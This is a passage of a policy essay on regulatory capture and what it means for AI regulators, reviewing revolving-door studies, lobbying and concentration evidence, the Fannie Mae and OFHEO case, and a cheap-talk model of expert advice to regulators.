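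Cooperation could be especially useful in AI because developers may notice dangerous behaviour that no rule required them to look for, and a company that expects a fine for every problem it reports has a reason to report fewer. Ayres and Braithwaite recommended that regulators start with persuasion and escalate to penalties if it fails. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute can only persuade, so their good relations with companies are a weaker form of this approach.

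The two authors also recognised that their method risks capture, because the discretion and repeated contact that build trust between a regulator and a company also let them make private bargains at the public's expense. The authors therefore wanted public-interest groups to take part as a third party.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

Any of these mechanisms could explain a single lenient decision. They make different predictions about a regulator's behaviour over time and across cases.

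| Mechanism | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Dependence on support (Huntington) | The regulator becomes lenient when its other supporters weaken, and the industry defends its budget and independence |
| Life cycle (Bernstein) | Leniency grows with age until a scandal or crisis interrupts it |
| Distribution of costs and benefits (Wilson) | The same regulator is strict on some rules and lenient on others, depending on who pays and who benefits |
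| Acquired regulation (Stigler) | Established companies ask for rules that keep out competitors |
| Balancing of support (Peltzman) | Stringency follows public concern and the business cycle, even if staff and contacts stay the same |
| Hidden evidence (Laffont and Tirole) | Unfavourable findings go missing, most often when a single finding is worth a great deal to the company |
| Career concerns | Officials treat likely future employers differently from other companies, especially shortly before leaving |
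| Cultural capture (Kwak) | Officials with nothing to gain are also lenient, mainly when the evidence is ambiguous |
| Cooperation (Ayres and Braithwaite) | Compliance improves after lenient treatment, and companies that cheat receive severe penalties |

If a government banned its AI testers from ever working for a developer and their decisions stayed just as lenient, career concerns would be an unlikely cause of the leniency, but a shared outlook could still be one. To look for hidden evidence, an investigator could compare the regulator's internal test records with its published reports. If the records contained serious findings missing from the reports, officials had withheld evidence. If both contained the same mild conclusions, the investigator would have to ask independent experts to reread the raw results.

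## How large is the effect of industry ties where it has been measured?

Most studies that measure industry influence look at the revolving door, because a change of job leaves a public record, unlike a shared outlook. Researchers link officials' decisions to the firms that later hired them, or compare officials who left with those who stayed. American patent examiners favoured their future employers by a wide margin, but government lawyers who left for firms that defend companies had been tougher than their colleagues.

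deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, call the prediction that ambitious officials will be lenient the rent-seeking hypothesis, since it assumes that employers are buying influence over the agency. Their human-capital hypothesis predicts strictness, because it assumes that employers want expertise in complicated rules.

### Patent examiners

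*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann 2018, working paper revised 2024) studies just over a million applications to the US Patent and Trademark Office. It links each application to the examiner who decided it and the firm that filed it, and identifies which firms later hired examiners. Nearly all of these employers were law firms that file applications for inventors. Examiners can earn more by moving to such firms, since an examiner with two years' experience earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000 in 2024, while a new patent attorney could earn up to $160,000.

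The strictest estimate compares a patent examiner's decisions on her future employer's applications with her decisions on other firms' applications, adjusting for how often other examiners granted the future employer's applications. The future employer's chance of getting a patent was 8.5 percentage points higher, compared with an average grant rate of 63%. With looser controls, the difference was as much as 11.9 points.

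Several other results count against the explanation that examiners simply admired a firm's work, and for that reason both approved its applications and later joined it. Examiners also favoured, by about 5 points, firms that never hired them but had offices in the same postal district as the firm that did. Their leniency towards future employers averaged 7.4 points in years of weak private job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth, when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left were more generous to firms near their old colleges, where they were more likely to end up working, but examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern.

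The favoured patents were also worse as measured by citations, a common but rough gauge of an invention's importance. Later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often than comparable ones. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist unit, so examiners could not have produced the effect by picking easy ones.

Yet patents granted by examiners who later left received 6% to 9% more citations overall than those granted by their colleagues. The examiners who left may have been better at their jobs except when a possible employer was involved. Tabakovic and Wollmann don't recommend banning such moves, because the office might lose good staff. They also stress that the pattern could arise without an explicit bargain, since an examiner may just avoid annoying someone she is about to ask for a job.

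This is the strongest evidence that public officials favour future employers, but the size of the effect may differ for AI regulators. Junior patent examiners decide many obscure cases, and their supervisors mostly approve the decisions with little checking. A decision to clear a frontier model would attract far more attention inside and outside the regulator.

### Credit rating analysts

Credit rating agencies are private companies, but their analysts, like regulators, judge firms that may later hire them. *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) cites former Representative Barney Frank's remark that it goes against human nature to criticise a firm and then hope for a job there.

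*Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared analysts' credit ratings with those of other agencies. It found that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before changing jobs, but not those of other firms. The inflated ratings also appeared to become less informative when compared with market measures of credit quality. The effect was modest, at roughly 10% of a standard deviation in the ratings, according to Tabakovic and Wollmann.

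Elisabeth Kempf's research on Moody's gives Frank less support. According to ProMarket, she found that analysts on average rated their future employers' securities no differently from others, but their performance on those securities began to worsen in their last year at the agency. An average over a whole career can therefore hide favours done shortly before an analyst leaves. Neither study involved public officials, whose employers usually don't lose customers over their mistakes.

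### Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission

deHaan and colleagues followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases over misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% later left for private law firms. The study compared them with the other lawyers on three outcomes: the damages the SEC collected, whether a criminal case ran alongside the civil one, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

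SEC lawyers who left for private firms won higher damages than other SEC lawyers in cases that involved damages, and did not differ from them on the remaining outcomes. The toughest enforcers were those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. An increase from the 50th to the 75th percentile on the study's measure of that specialisation was associated with 28% higher damages, and with criminal proceedings being 6.8% more likely and charges against the chief executive 7.4% more likely.

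The result may reflect talent rather than ambition, since talented lawyers may win bigger cases and also get better job offers. However, the study controlled for lawyers' education and experience, and it did not find tougher enforcement by those who left for firms without an SEC practice. The distinction matters little for the public, because under both explanations the departing lawyers had enforced the law more aggressively than their colleagues.

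However, enforcement was weaker on some outcomes when lawyers who later joined specialist firms had worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or when those firms already employed many former SEC staff. Firms are most likely to be hiring for contacts in these circumstances. In a smaller sample, lawyers who had come to the SEC from private law firms were no more lenient than their colleagues, which is mildly reassuring for an AI regulator that has to recruit from industry.

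The study covers only cases the SEC had decided to bring. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could have recommended no charges, and the SEC does not release data on people it investigated but did not charge. deHaan and colleagues looked for indirect signs of such leniency in cases with heavy press coverage, which are harder to drop quietly, and found none.

### When each prediction holds

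The patent and SEC results can be reconciled because the researchers tested different things. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested whether an examiner treats a particular firm better than others, while deHaan and colleagues tested whether SEC lawyers who leave are more lenient overall than those who stay. An official can be strict with most firms but lenient with the one she hopes to join, and the patent data suggest that many examiners behaved this way.

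Employers also differ in how much they gain from an official's leniency. A law firm that files patents gains directly when the examiner grants them. A law firm that defends companies might like a lenient opponent in a current case, but it can sell a tough prosecutor's skills to future clients who fear the SEC. AI developers are more like the patent firms, because a tester who leaves the regulator for a developer works directly for the company whose models she judged.

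*The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) similarly concludes from the wider literature that how desirable the revolving door is can vary by agency.

Two studies of finance fit the human-capital hypothesis better. Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that American financial firms became less risky after hiring former regulators. A firm that hired them to protect dangerous business would probably take more risk. But the hiring may not have caused the change, since a firm that has decided to be more cautious may hire a former regulator to help.

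*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) traced the careers of American bank regulators from published CVs. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what we would expect if leniency earned them jobs. The paper suggests that strict and complicated regulation makes a regulator's knowledge more valuable to banks, which could also tempt regulators to make rules more complicated than necessary. Because the study measures flows of workers across states, it could miss an examiner who did a favour for one bank.

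Makkai and Braithwaite's *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992) reports what Australian nursing-home inspectors said about their attitudes, which career records cannot show. Capture had three fairly separate parts: identifying with the industry, sympathising with its problems, and lacking toughness. The inspectors' past or hoped-for jobs in the industry were only weakly linked to these attitudes. An inspector who sympathised with a nursing home's difficulties could still give it a poor rating, so a regulator that screened its staff for sympathy with AI developers might remove the wrong people.

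### Political spending and nuclear inspections

A company can also influence a regulator without offering anyone a job. Gordon and Hafer (2005), in *Flexing Muscle*, argue that companies spend money on politics partly to show regulators that they are willing to fight. In their account, an agency that expects a company to take every dispute to politicians may decide not to pursue some disputes, even if no one bribes or contacts an inspector.

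Gordon and Hafer's model predicts that large political donors will comply less with the rules than small donors, and that the regulator will nevertheless monitor the large donors less. They compared the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspections of 63 privately operated plants with the political spending of the plants' parent companies, and report strong evidence for this prediction. They found more qualified support for a second prediction, that companies with publicly visible problems cut their political spending.

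Companies chose how much to spend, so the comparison is less convincing than it would be if spending had been assigned at random. Compliance is also hard to measure where inspections are rare, because inspectors find fewer violations when they make fewer visits. Still, the commissioners' protection from removal did not stop a company from complaining to Congress.

### Favourable treatment without capture

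A regulator may favour large, established firms for reasons unrelated to their influence. Daniel Carpenter made this argument about the US Food and Drug Administration in *Protection without Capture* (2004). In his model, the regulator learns about a drug while reviewing it, worries about its own reputation, and cannot easily undo an approval. Companies it knows well can get faster approval because it starts with less uncertainty about them. Early drugs for a disease can also be approved faster than later ones, because patients without a treatment press harder for a decision.

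A regulator that applies the same standard to every company can still require more than twice as many tests from a newcomer as from an established company, even if neither lobbies. Suppose, as an invented example, that a regulator approves a product once it is 95% sure the product is safe, or odds of 19 to 1, and that each successful test doubles the odds. The established company's record makes the regulator 90% sure at the start, or 9 to 1, so that company needs two successful tests. The regulator knows nothing about the newcomer and starts at even odds, so the newcomer needs five.

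So if an AI regulator cleared the largest developers' models faster than a start-up's, that alone would not show that it had been captured. The explanation can be tested, though. A newcomer's disadvantage should shrink as it builds up a record, and the established company's products should be at least as safe after approval as the newcomer's. If they caused more harm, the regulator's confidence in the established company was misplaced, and industry influence would become a more plausible explanation.

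### Two supervisors at the same bank

Firms are rarely matched with regulators at random, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a regulator's design. American banking comes closest to an experiment. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have alternated at most state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used examinations from 1996 to 2010 to compare how state and federal examiners rated the same bank under the same rules. Because the schedule is fixed in advance, federal examiners were no more likely than state examiners to arrive just as a bank got into trouble.

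Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (little concern) to 5 (extreme concern). Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners 38%. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal decisions. On average, a switch from state to federal supervision worsened a bank's rating by about a third of the standard deviation of that bank's own ratings over time. The difference was largest in the score for management, which depends most on the examiner's judgement.

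Banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned lower returns under federal supervision, although each extra quarter of it changed these figures by only 3% to 5% of a standard deviation. Their lending growth did not change.

Stricter ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, so Agarwal and colleagues checked what happened to the banks afterwards. More banks failed where state examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones. A bank was also about 40% more likely to get into severe difficulty if the past gap between its federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger. These are correlations, and in the 2014 journal version Agarwal and colleagues claimed only that inconsistent supervision "may adversely impact" the effectiveness of regulation.

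To explain the leniency, they examined which factors widened the gap between state and federal ratings. The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference in each factor.

| Factor | How much more lenient state examiners were, relative to federal ones |
|---|---|
| Higher local unemployment | About 50% |
| Larger bank | About 30% |
| Fewer state examiners who later found jobs in finance | About 25% |
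| Weaker growth in local house prices | About 20% |
| Less spending on training examiners | About 10% |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that state supervisors were lenient with banks mainly to protect the local economy, and partly because they lacked money and skilled staff. General measures of corruption in a state did not explain the leniency. The revolving door did not explain it either, since fewer examiners moved into finance in the lenient states.

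The evidence against the revolving door as an explanation for leniency is weaker than it first appears. Agarwal and colleagues use the share of examiners who later found jobs in finance to measure both examiner quality and the revolving door. If good examiners are strict and ambitious ones are lenient, that share reflects only the balance of the two effects. In a January 2012 draft, they had written that industry capture could explain some of the differences between states. The leniency towards larger banks could arise because state supervisors charge fees in proportion to a bank's assets, or because large banks employ more local people and are harder to understand.

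The comparison covers only banks that were small and had been healthy at their previous examination. Its main result still matters for choosing a form of AI regulator, because state examiners applied the same rules as federal ones but reached more lenient conclusions when local jobs were at risk. A ministry with a dual mandate would have a similar motive to be lenient.

Researchers still use the rotation. *Supervising Failing Banks*, a presentation from February 2026, treats it as a source of nearly random differences in how strictly examiners treated banks at the start of the 2008 financial crisis. The presentation's premise is that a bank whose examiners identified it as troubled early would probably face closer scrutiny for the rest of the crisis.

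### What these comparisons miss

Almost all of these studies compare some officials with others, so they cannot detect leniency that all officials share. If every patent examiner were equally overgenerous to every law firm, the studies would find no difference between firms that later hired examiners and firms that did not. State bank examiners are lenient compared with federal examiners, but the federal examiners may also have been too lenient. These methods are therefore least likely to detect cultural capture, which affects a whole agency's outlook.

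The studies also concentrate on decisions that are numerous and recorded, such as patents, ratings and lawsuits. Few cover rulemaking, where one official's change to a threshold can matter more than hundreds of inspections. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, considered the research on SEC enforcement staff inconclusive. Senior leaders may also differ from their staff because they set an agency's priorities, and there are too few of them for a large statistical study.

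Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the SEC, cited an academic study of SEC lawyers' careers to argue that the revolving door does not weaken enforcement. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, replied in *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* that the revolving door's subtle effects may not lend themselves to this kind of quantitative study. The objection is fair, but critics cannot assume that effects too subtle to measure are large.

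The most serious gap for AI is the shortage of evidence on rare disasters. Suppose a lenient regulator doubled the chance of a severe accident at each of 63 nuclear plants, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 a year. There would still be about a 28% chance of going ten years without an accident at any of the plants, compared with about 53% at the lower risk. Researchers can count violations and near misses instead, but only those that inspectors or companies find and record, and a lenient regulator may record fewer of them.

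## Does industry influence grow when the regulated firms are few?

A frontier AI regulator would oversee perhaps a dozen firms, whereas the patent examiners, bank supervisors and SEC lawyers whom researchers have studied dealt with hundreds or thousands. A well-known theory predicts that a small group of firms will get more of what it wants from government than a large one, but the evidence for it is mixed.

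### Who would pay for a lobbying campaign

The theory comes from Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which is about free riders. If a lobbying campaign wins a favourable rule, every firm in the industry benefits, including those that paid nothing. A firm will therefore pay for the whole campaign itself only if its share of the gain exceeds the cost.

Suppose a rule change is worth $1 billion to an industry, and the campaign to win it costs $50 million. If the industry has four equal firms, each gains $250 million, and any one of them would pay for the campaign alone. If it has 1,000 equal firms, each gains $1 million, and none would pay for it alone. The break-even point is 20 firms, so in this example a single firm would have reason to fund the campaign whether the industry had five firms or fifteen.

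Because a campaign can fail, one of the four firms would pay the $50 million cost alone only if the campaign raised the chance of winning its $250 million gain by more than 20 percentage points. If the four shared the cost, 5 points would be enough. Olson's entry on *collective action* (2008) in an economics dictionary explains why a few large firms can agree to share costs. Each firm's contribution visibly affects the others' profits, so they have a reason to bargain, whereas in a group of a million nobody notices whether one member has paid.

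The size of the largest firm can matter more than the number of firms. If one firm among 1,000 expected a tenth of the gain from a rule change, or $100 million, it would pay for the lobbying campaign, and the other 999 would benefit without contributing. The public is in the weakest position. If the same rule change cost 300 million people $2 billion in total, each would lose less than $7, which is too little for most people to write a letter to object.

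Olson's prediction has exceptions. Large groups can organise if they offer members something that outsiders cannot get, as doctors' associations do with referrals and insurance. Esteban and Ray, in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, show that large groups can also have an advantage if lobbying becomes harder the more of it each member does. Suppose a member's cost rises with the square of its effort. Ten units of effort then cost a single firm 100, but they cost ten firms a total of 10 if each contributes one unit. In their model, when costs rise at least this steeply, larger groups are more effective even if members must divide the prize. Costs may rise this way for visits to legislators, since 1,000 local businesses can each see their own representative. This seems less true of advertising, which one rich company can buy as easily as many small ones.

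### Dependence on a few firms

A regulator that oversees only a few firms can depend on each of them for information, whatever their lobbying budgets. If it oversees four firms and falls out with one, it loses a quarter of its sources, while a regulator of 1,000 firms would still have 999. Losing a source would hurt CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute most, because developers give them access voluntarily.

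When few firms are regulated, the regulator's staff also have fewer places to work if they leave. Patent examiners favoured the firms that later hired them. If only four companies want an AI tester's skills, nearly every decision she makes affects a possible employer. The risk of favouritism is smaller if the companies are rivals, since a strict decision against one may not offend the others.

Some firms are also too important to close. Ayres and Braithwaite put the loss of a licence at the top of their pyramid of penalties, but that threat works only if the regulator can carry it out. If one of two firms supplies half of something the economy needs every day, its managers know the government will have to keep it running.

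### When rivals protect the public

There are also good reasons to expect less influence when firms are few. An agency can put a full-time team inside each of four companies, which it could not do with 1,000. Journalists and legislators know the companies' names and notice when one fails. Rivals understand each other's products and may report violations that officials miss.

Rivals have reason to oppose each other when a rule would benefit one at the other's expense. If dropping a safety test would save each of two developers $100 million, neither has a reason to object. But if an exemption would move $100 million of profit from one developer to the other, the loser would spend up to that amount to stop it. Rivalry therefore protects the public best against favours to a single firm, and hardly at all against a rule that is too weak for everyone. Even when a rival objects, the regulator can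 settle the dispute by giving both firms the exemption, which can leave the public worse off.

Companies seem to see each other as allies more often than as opponents. *The Logic of Private and Collective Action* (Hansen, Mitchell and Drope, 2005) cites a survey from the 1980s in which almost 90% of respondents named other corporations as allies and 23% named any business as an antagonist.

Firms may nonetheless want their rivals to be safe if one company's accident would bring stricter rules for all of them. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators began inspecting each other's plants for this reason.

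### What the lobbying data show

If Olson was right, firms in concentrated industries, where a few companies make most of the sales, should be more active in politics. Hansen and colleagues reviewed 15 earlier studies and found that most reported no such relationship. None found that concentration had a consistently significant effect on the political activity of individual firms.

Hansen and colleagues then tested the idea on about 1,200 large companies in the 1999–2000 American election cycle, using several measures of concentration. About two-thirds of the companies were politically active, but concentration still explained little. The researchers suggest that companies often want something for themselves alone, such as a government contract or relief from one regulator's order. A company that keeps the whole benefit has no free-rider problem, however many competitors it has. The spending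 fits this explanation, since companies that lobbied spent over $1 million on it on average, while companies that made campaign contributions gave about $150,000.

Some earlier studies found that campaign contributions rose with concentration up to a point and then fell. One explanation is that companies with enough control over their market need less help from government. That explanation is more convincing for prices than for safety rules, since a company cannot use market power to avoid a test that the law requires.

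A newer study, *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024), found a clearer effect by comparing American companies' political spending before and after they merged, using data from 1999 to 2017. It added the merging companies' spending together in both periods so that the merger itself would not count as an increase. After the average merger, lobbying rose by $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or about 15% to 35%. Companies were also 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points more likely to set up their first in-house lobbying team, a large change when only 8% of companies lobbied at the start. The evidence on campaign contributions was weaker.

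Their explanation is that competition between firms reduces the profits from a favourable rule. If two airlines win protection from a third, they may still compete on fares until passengers get much of the benefit. A merged airline keeps more of that benefit, so it has more reason to lobby. The increase was larger when the merging companies were in the same industry, which fits this account, and trade associations also spent more.

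Companies may have merged for reasons that would also have made them lobby more. Cowgill and colleagues therefore checked whether lobbying rose before mergers and found little sign of it. They got similar results from a second method based on economy-wide merger waves. But the merged companies were also larger, and larger companies generally lobby more, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of having fewer rivals from the effect of being bigger. Equitable Growth's *New research suggests connections between market concentration and the exercise of political power* adds that much lobbying goes unreported.

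The main weakness of lobbying spending as evidence about regulators is that it doesn't measure influence. After a merger, a company might spend 30% more on lobbying without changing any rules. Hansen and colleagues mention a few studies of government decisions, including one on Environmental Protection Agency rules, and these found no clear effect of concentration either.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

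An American housing regulator that oversaw only two firms, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, shows how these pressures can combine. The companies buy mortgages from lenders, guarantee the payments and sell the mortgages to investors as securities. Congress chartered both companies, but private shareholders owned them. Both could borrow very cheaply because investors assumed the government would rescue them.

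In 1992 Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to keep Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac financially sound. It was part of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), but its director had a five-year term and could make most safety decisions without the housing secretary's approval. HUD kept the power to approve the two firms' new products and to set targets for lending to people on modest incomes.

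The two firms paid for the office through fees, but OFHEO could spend the money only after Congress approved its budget each year. The firms could therefore weaken their regulator without persuading anyone who worked there. According to OFHEO's *Report of the Special Examination of Fannie Mae* (2006), Fannie Mae's lobbyists worked to keep the office poorly funded and dependent on the annual vote. They wanted OFHEO to rely so heavily on the company's information and expertise that Fannie Mae would "essentially be regulated only by itself". Between 1999 and 2008 the two firms reported spending more than $164 million on lobbying.

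The 1992 law also set how much capital the firms had to hold against losses. In *Testimony of James B. Lockhart* (2010), OFHEO's last director said that they needed only 0.45% of the value of the mortgages they guaranteed, so a loss of half a percent on those mortgages would have used up all of it. OFHEO had to write a more sophisticated capital rule by December 1994 but did not finish it until 2001. That July, a lawyer for Fannie Mae asked a colleague whether the housing secretary, who headed OFHEO's parent department, might "come to our aid" against the rule.

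OFHEO oversaw only two firms, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but still failed to notice what was wrong with them. On June 4, 2003, it told Congress that both were "financially sound and well-managed", according to a Senate Banking Committee hearing record. Five days later, Freddie Mac announced that its three top executives were leaving. The company had understated its profits by about $5 billion, partly to make them look steadier. The problem came to light after a new outside auditor went through the accounts. Fannie Mae had not exposed its rival. A U.S. House committee chairman later said that the firms' former leaders had misled OFHEO, Congress and the public.

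OFHEO then began a special examination of Fannie Mae. According to *Fannie Bond Lobbied on Investigation* (2006), the company's lobbyists worked with the staff of Senator Christopher Bond, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for HUD's budget. Bond sent HUD's inspector general a letter, apparently drafted by the lobbyists, asking for an investigation into whether OFHEO had leaked confidential information. Fannie Mae also sought a clause in a spending bill that would withhold part of OFHEO's funding until its director, Armando Falcon, left. In April 2004 one of the company's lawyers proposed suing OFHEO and noted that it could do so jointly with Freddie Mac, which competed with Fannie Mae for mortgages but shared its interest in a weak regulator.

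The campaign against the examination mostly failed. Inman's *Federal regulator turned tough after Freddie Mac scandal* (2004) reported that Congress dropped a proposal to withhold $10 million and raised OFHEO's budget by about half, to $59.2 million. The inspector general's inquiry produced an embarrassing report, but HUD took no action. According to American Banker's *OFHEO in the Hot Seat*, OFHEO employees had told investigators that their leaders cared less about the firms' soundness than about repairing the agency's reputation after the Freddie Mac affair.

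In December 2004 the SEC agreed with OFHEO that Fannie Mae's accounting was improper, and the company's chief executive left. OFHEO's final report in 2006 estimated that the company had overstated its income and capital by $10.6 billion. Fannie Mae paid a $400 million penalty and agreed to stop expanding its own holdings of mortgages. OFHEO had no clear power to impose the same limit on Freddie Mac, so its director, James Lockhart, had to persuade Freddie Mac's board to accept it voluntarily.

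The pressure returned when the mortgage market began to fail in 2007. Both firms, with support from members of Congress, pressed OFHEO to lift its limits so that they could buy more mortgages. OFHEO refused in August, but the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *FCIC Final Report* records that it later loosened the limits even as the firms lost billions. In March 2008, OFHEO cut the firms' extra capital requirement from 30% to 20%. Loosening the rules may have been a reasonable attempt to stop the housing market from collapsing, since other buyers had disappeared, but it also left the firms with less protection against growing losses.

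Congress replaced OFHEO with the Federal Housing Finance Agency on July 30, 2008. The new agency stood outside HUD, took over most of HUD's powers over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and could spend the fees they paid without annual approval from Congress. Thirty-eight days later it had to take control of both companies. The Treasury eventually put about $190 billion into them.

### Two firms or a bad statute?

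Most of OFHEO's legal weaknesses came from its statute, and Congress could correct them without changing the number of firms.

| Weakness | Main cause | After the 2008 law |
|---|---|---|
| Annual vote on its budget | Design | Agency spends the fees directly |
| Capital minimums fixed by Congress | Design | Agency can set higher ones |
| No power to wind up a failed firm | Design | Agency has the power |
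| HUD controlled lending targets and new products | Design | Agency controls both |
| Mortgage market could not do without either firm | Few, very large firms | Unchanged |
| Both firms wanted weak regulation | Few firms with a shared interest | Unchanged |

New legal powers did not solve the problem of size. The agency could have put the firms into receivership and begun to wind them up. By Lockhart's account, it chose to run them instead, partly because stopping them could have caused the mortgage market to collapse.

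The number of firms probably also affected the design. Each firm had enough at stake in the 1992 law to make lobbying alone worthwhile, as Olson would have predicted. In 2004 Daniel Mudd, then Fannie Mae's chief operating officer, wrote that the company used to be able to "write, or have written, rules that worked for us". Bank supervisors had stronger powers than OFHEO and oversaw thousands of firms, but they also failed to prevent the crisis, so having many firms does not guarantee good supervision.

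Much of this account comes from OFHEO and its last director, who both had reasons to blame the firms and Congress. The quotations from internal e-mails are harder to dismiss and are good evidence that Fannie Mae intended to weaken its regulator. Investigators can rarely document such intent in claims of regulatory capture.

The new agency later lost its independence in a different way. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the president could dismiss its director at will, and in March 2025 a new director, Bill Pulte, made himself chairman of both companies. This left the companies with little power over their regulator, because the president's appointee now led both the agency and their boards.

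### How many frontier developers are there?

AI laws use thresholds to define which developers they cover, so any count is an estimate. California's strictest duties apply to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. That almost certainly includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Microsoft, Amazon and large Chinese companies such as Alibaba may also qualify, depending on how much computing their own models used, so a reasonable estimate is five to ten companies. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, and applies no revenue test, so its rules probably reach a dozen developers or more.

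By Olson's arithmetic, the difference hardly matters. Each of twelve equally sized developers would gain $83 million from the $1 billion rule change, more than the $50 million cost of the whole campaign. Real developers are far from equal in size, so the largest would have even more reason to pay.

New entrants could still change the politics of regulation. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers more companies. Thresholds can also miss strong competitors. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 with open weights, so anyone could download and run it. By the standard estimation method, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold, yet it performed close to the leading American models of the time.

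Developers of open-weight models want different rules from companies that sell access to closed ones. For example, open developers couldn't comply with a duty to withdraw a dangerous model, which would only be a burden for closed developers, because copies of open models are already on other people's computers. Disagreements like this could keep either side from writing the rules alone, and AI companies and their investors have already funded opposing sides in election campaigns. But both sides have a financial interest in getting a regulator to drop an expensive test.

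Frontier developers are also easier to replace than Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were. If a regulator suspended one company's newest model, most customers could use an older version or switch to a rival. The American government restricted or delayed individual models in 2026 without any collapse like the one Lockhart feared. Suspension would be much harder if every leading model shared a flaw, because customers would have no alternative. The threat of suspension will also weaken as hospitals, banks and armed forces come to depend on a particular company's systems.

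### Is AI unusually prone to capture?

Metcalf (2025) argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) summarises Metcalf's three reasons: the industry innovates rapidly, companies know more than their regulators, and resources are concentrated in a few firms.

Concentration is the least distinctive of the three features. Two companies build most of the world's large airliners, and OFHEO also regulated just two firms. The lobbying studies do not show that concentrated industries reliably do more to influence government, let alone that they succeed. Metcalf's argument about resources is stronger than the one about numbers, since a company with billions of dollars in revenue can afford a $50 million campaign however many rivals it has. Concentration probably does the most harm when combined with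 the other two features, because a regulator that cannot judge a new model for itself has very few companies to ask.

Metcalf is mainly concerned that powerful organisations will use regulation to enrich themselves unjustly, including through the barriers to new competitors that worried Stigler. Fannie Mae is a poor precedent for this danger because it mostly wanted weaker supervision.

Dickinson concludes more broadly that legislators should mostly leave new technologies to existing general law, and cites California's 2018 privacy act as a warning. Lobbyists helped soften the act, and large companies could bear its costs more easily than small ones. But the act existed only because legislators wanted to head off a stricter ballot proposal that Alastair Mactaggart, a wealthy property developer, had paid for. Mactaggart pushed legislators to act on privacy, as Ralph Nader had on car safety.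 Donors who fund AI safety groups can do the same, though the public has no say in which risks they care about.

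## What happens when the regulated firms hold most of the technical expertise?

A regulator that knows less about a product than the company that built it has to decide how far to trust the company. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s and found that an honest regulator can sometimes do best by letting the company decide, even when the regulator knows that the company wants weaker rules than the public does. This gives the company influence without any bribery or deception.

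### A model of expert advice

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model. An expert who knows something a decision-maker doesn't sends them a message, and the decision-maker then makes a choice that affects both. Sending the message does not itself make the expert better or worse off, and the decision-maker cannot check it, so economists call it cheap talk.

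Suppose a product's true risk, θ, is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The firm knows θ and the regulator does not. The regulator chooses a level of strictness, y, and wants it to equal θ. The firm wants y to be lower than θ by b, the firm's bias. The regulator's loss is (y − θ)² and the firm's is (y − (θ − b))², so one large mistake is worse than several small ones that add up to the same size.

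A regulator with no information chooses 0.5, the middle of the range, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. Now suppose the regulator asks the firm for advice, and the firm's bias is 0.1. If the regulator believed every report, a firm with a risk of 0.7 would report 0.6. The regulator could correct for this by adding 0.1 to every report, but the firm would then subtract 0.2, and the regulator could never believe an exact report.

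A vague report can be believable. In the best case for the regulator, the firm reports only whether the risk is above or below 0.7. The regulator then sets its strictness at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.85 for "above" and 0.35 for "below". At a risk of exactly 0.7, the firm would like a strictness of 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both. It prefers the stricter response when the risk is higher than 0.7 and the weaker one when it is lower, so it has no reason to lie. The regulator's average loss falls to (0.7³ + 0.3³)/12, or 0.031.

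The regulator does better still by letting the firm decide. The firm uses everything it knows and sets strictness 0.1 too low, which gives the regulator a loss of 0.1², or 0.010. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that delegating to a better-informed agent beats asking for its advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes the outcome worse unless the conflict is extreme, because the agent shapes its proposals to avoid a veto, and they then reveal less of what it knows.

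With a bias of 0.3, the firm cannot give credible advice, because even vague advice stops being credible once the bias reaches 0.25. Delegating to the firm produces a loss of 0.090, so the regulator does slightly better by ignoring the firm and guessing.

| What the regulator does | Average loss if b = 0.1 | Average loss if b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Follows the firm's best credible advice | 0.031 | 0.083 (no credible advice) |
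| Lets the firm decide | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Runs a rough test of its own, showing only whether the risk is above 0.5 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Runs a perfect test of its own | 0 | 0 |

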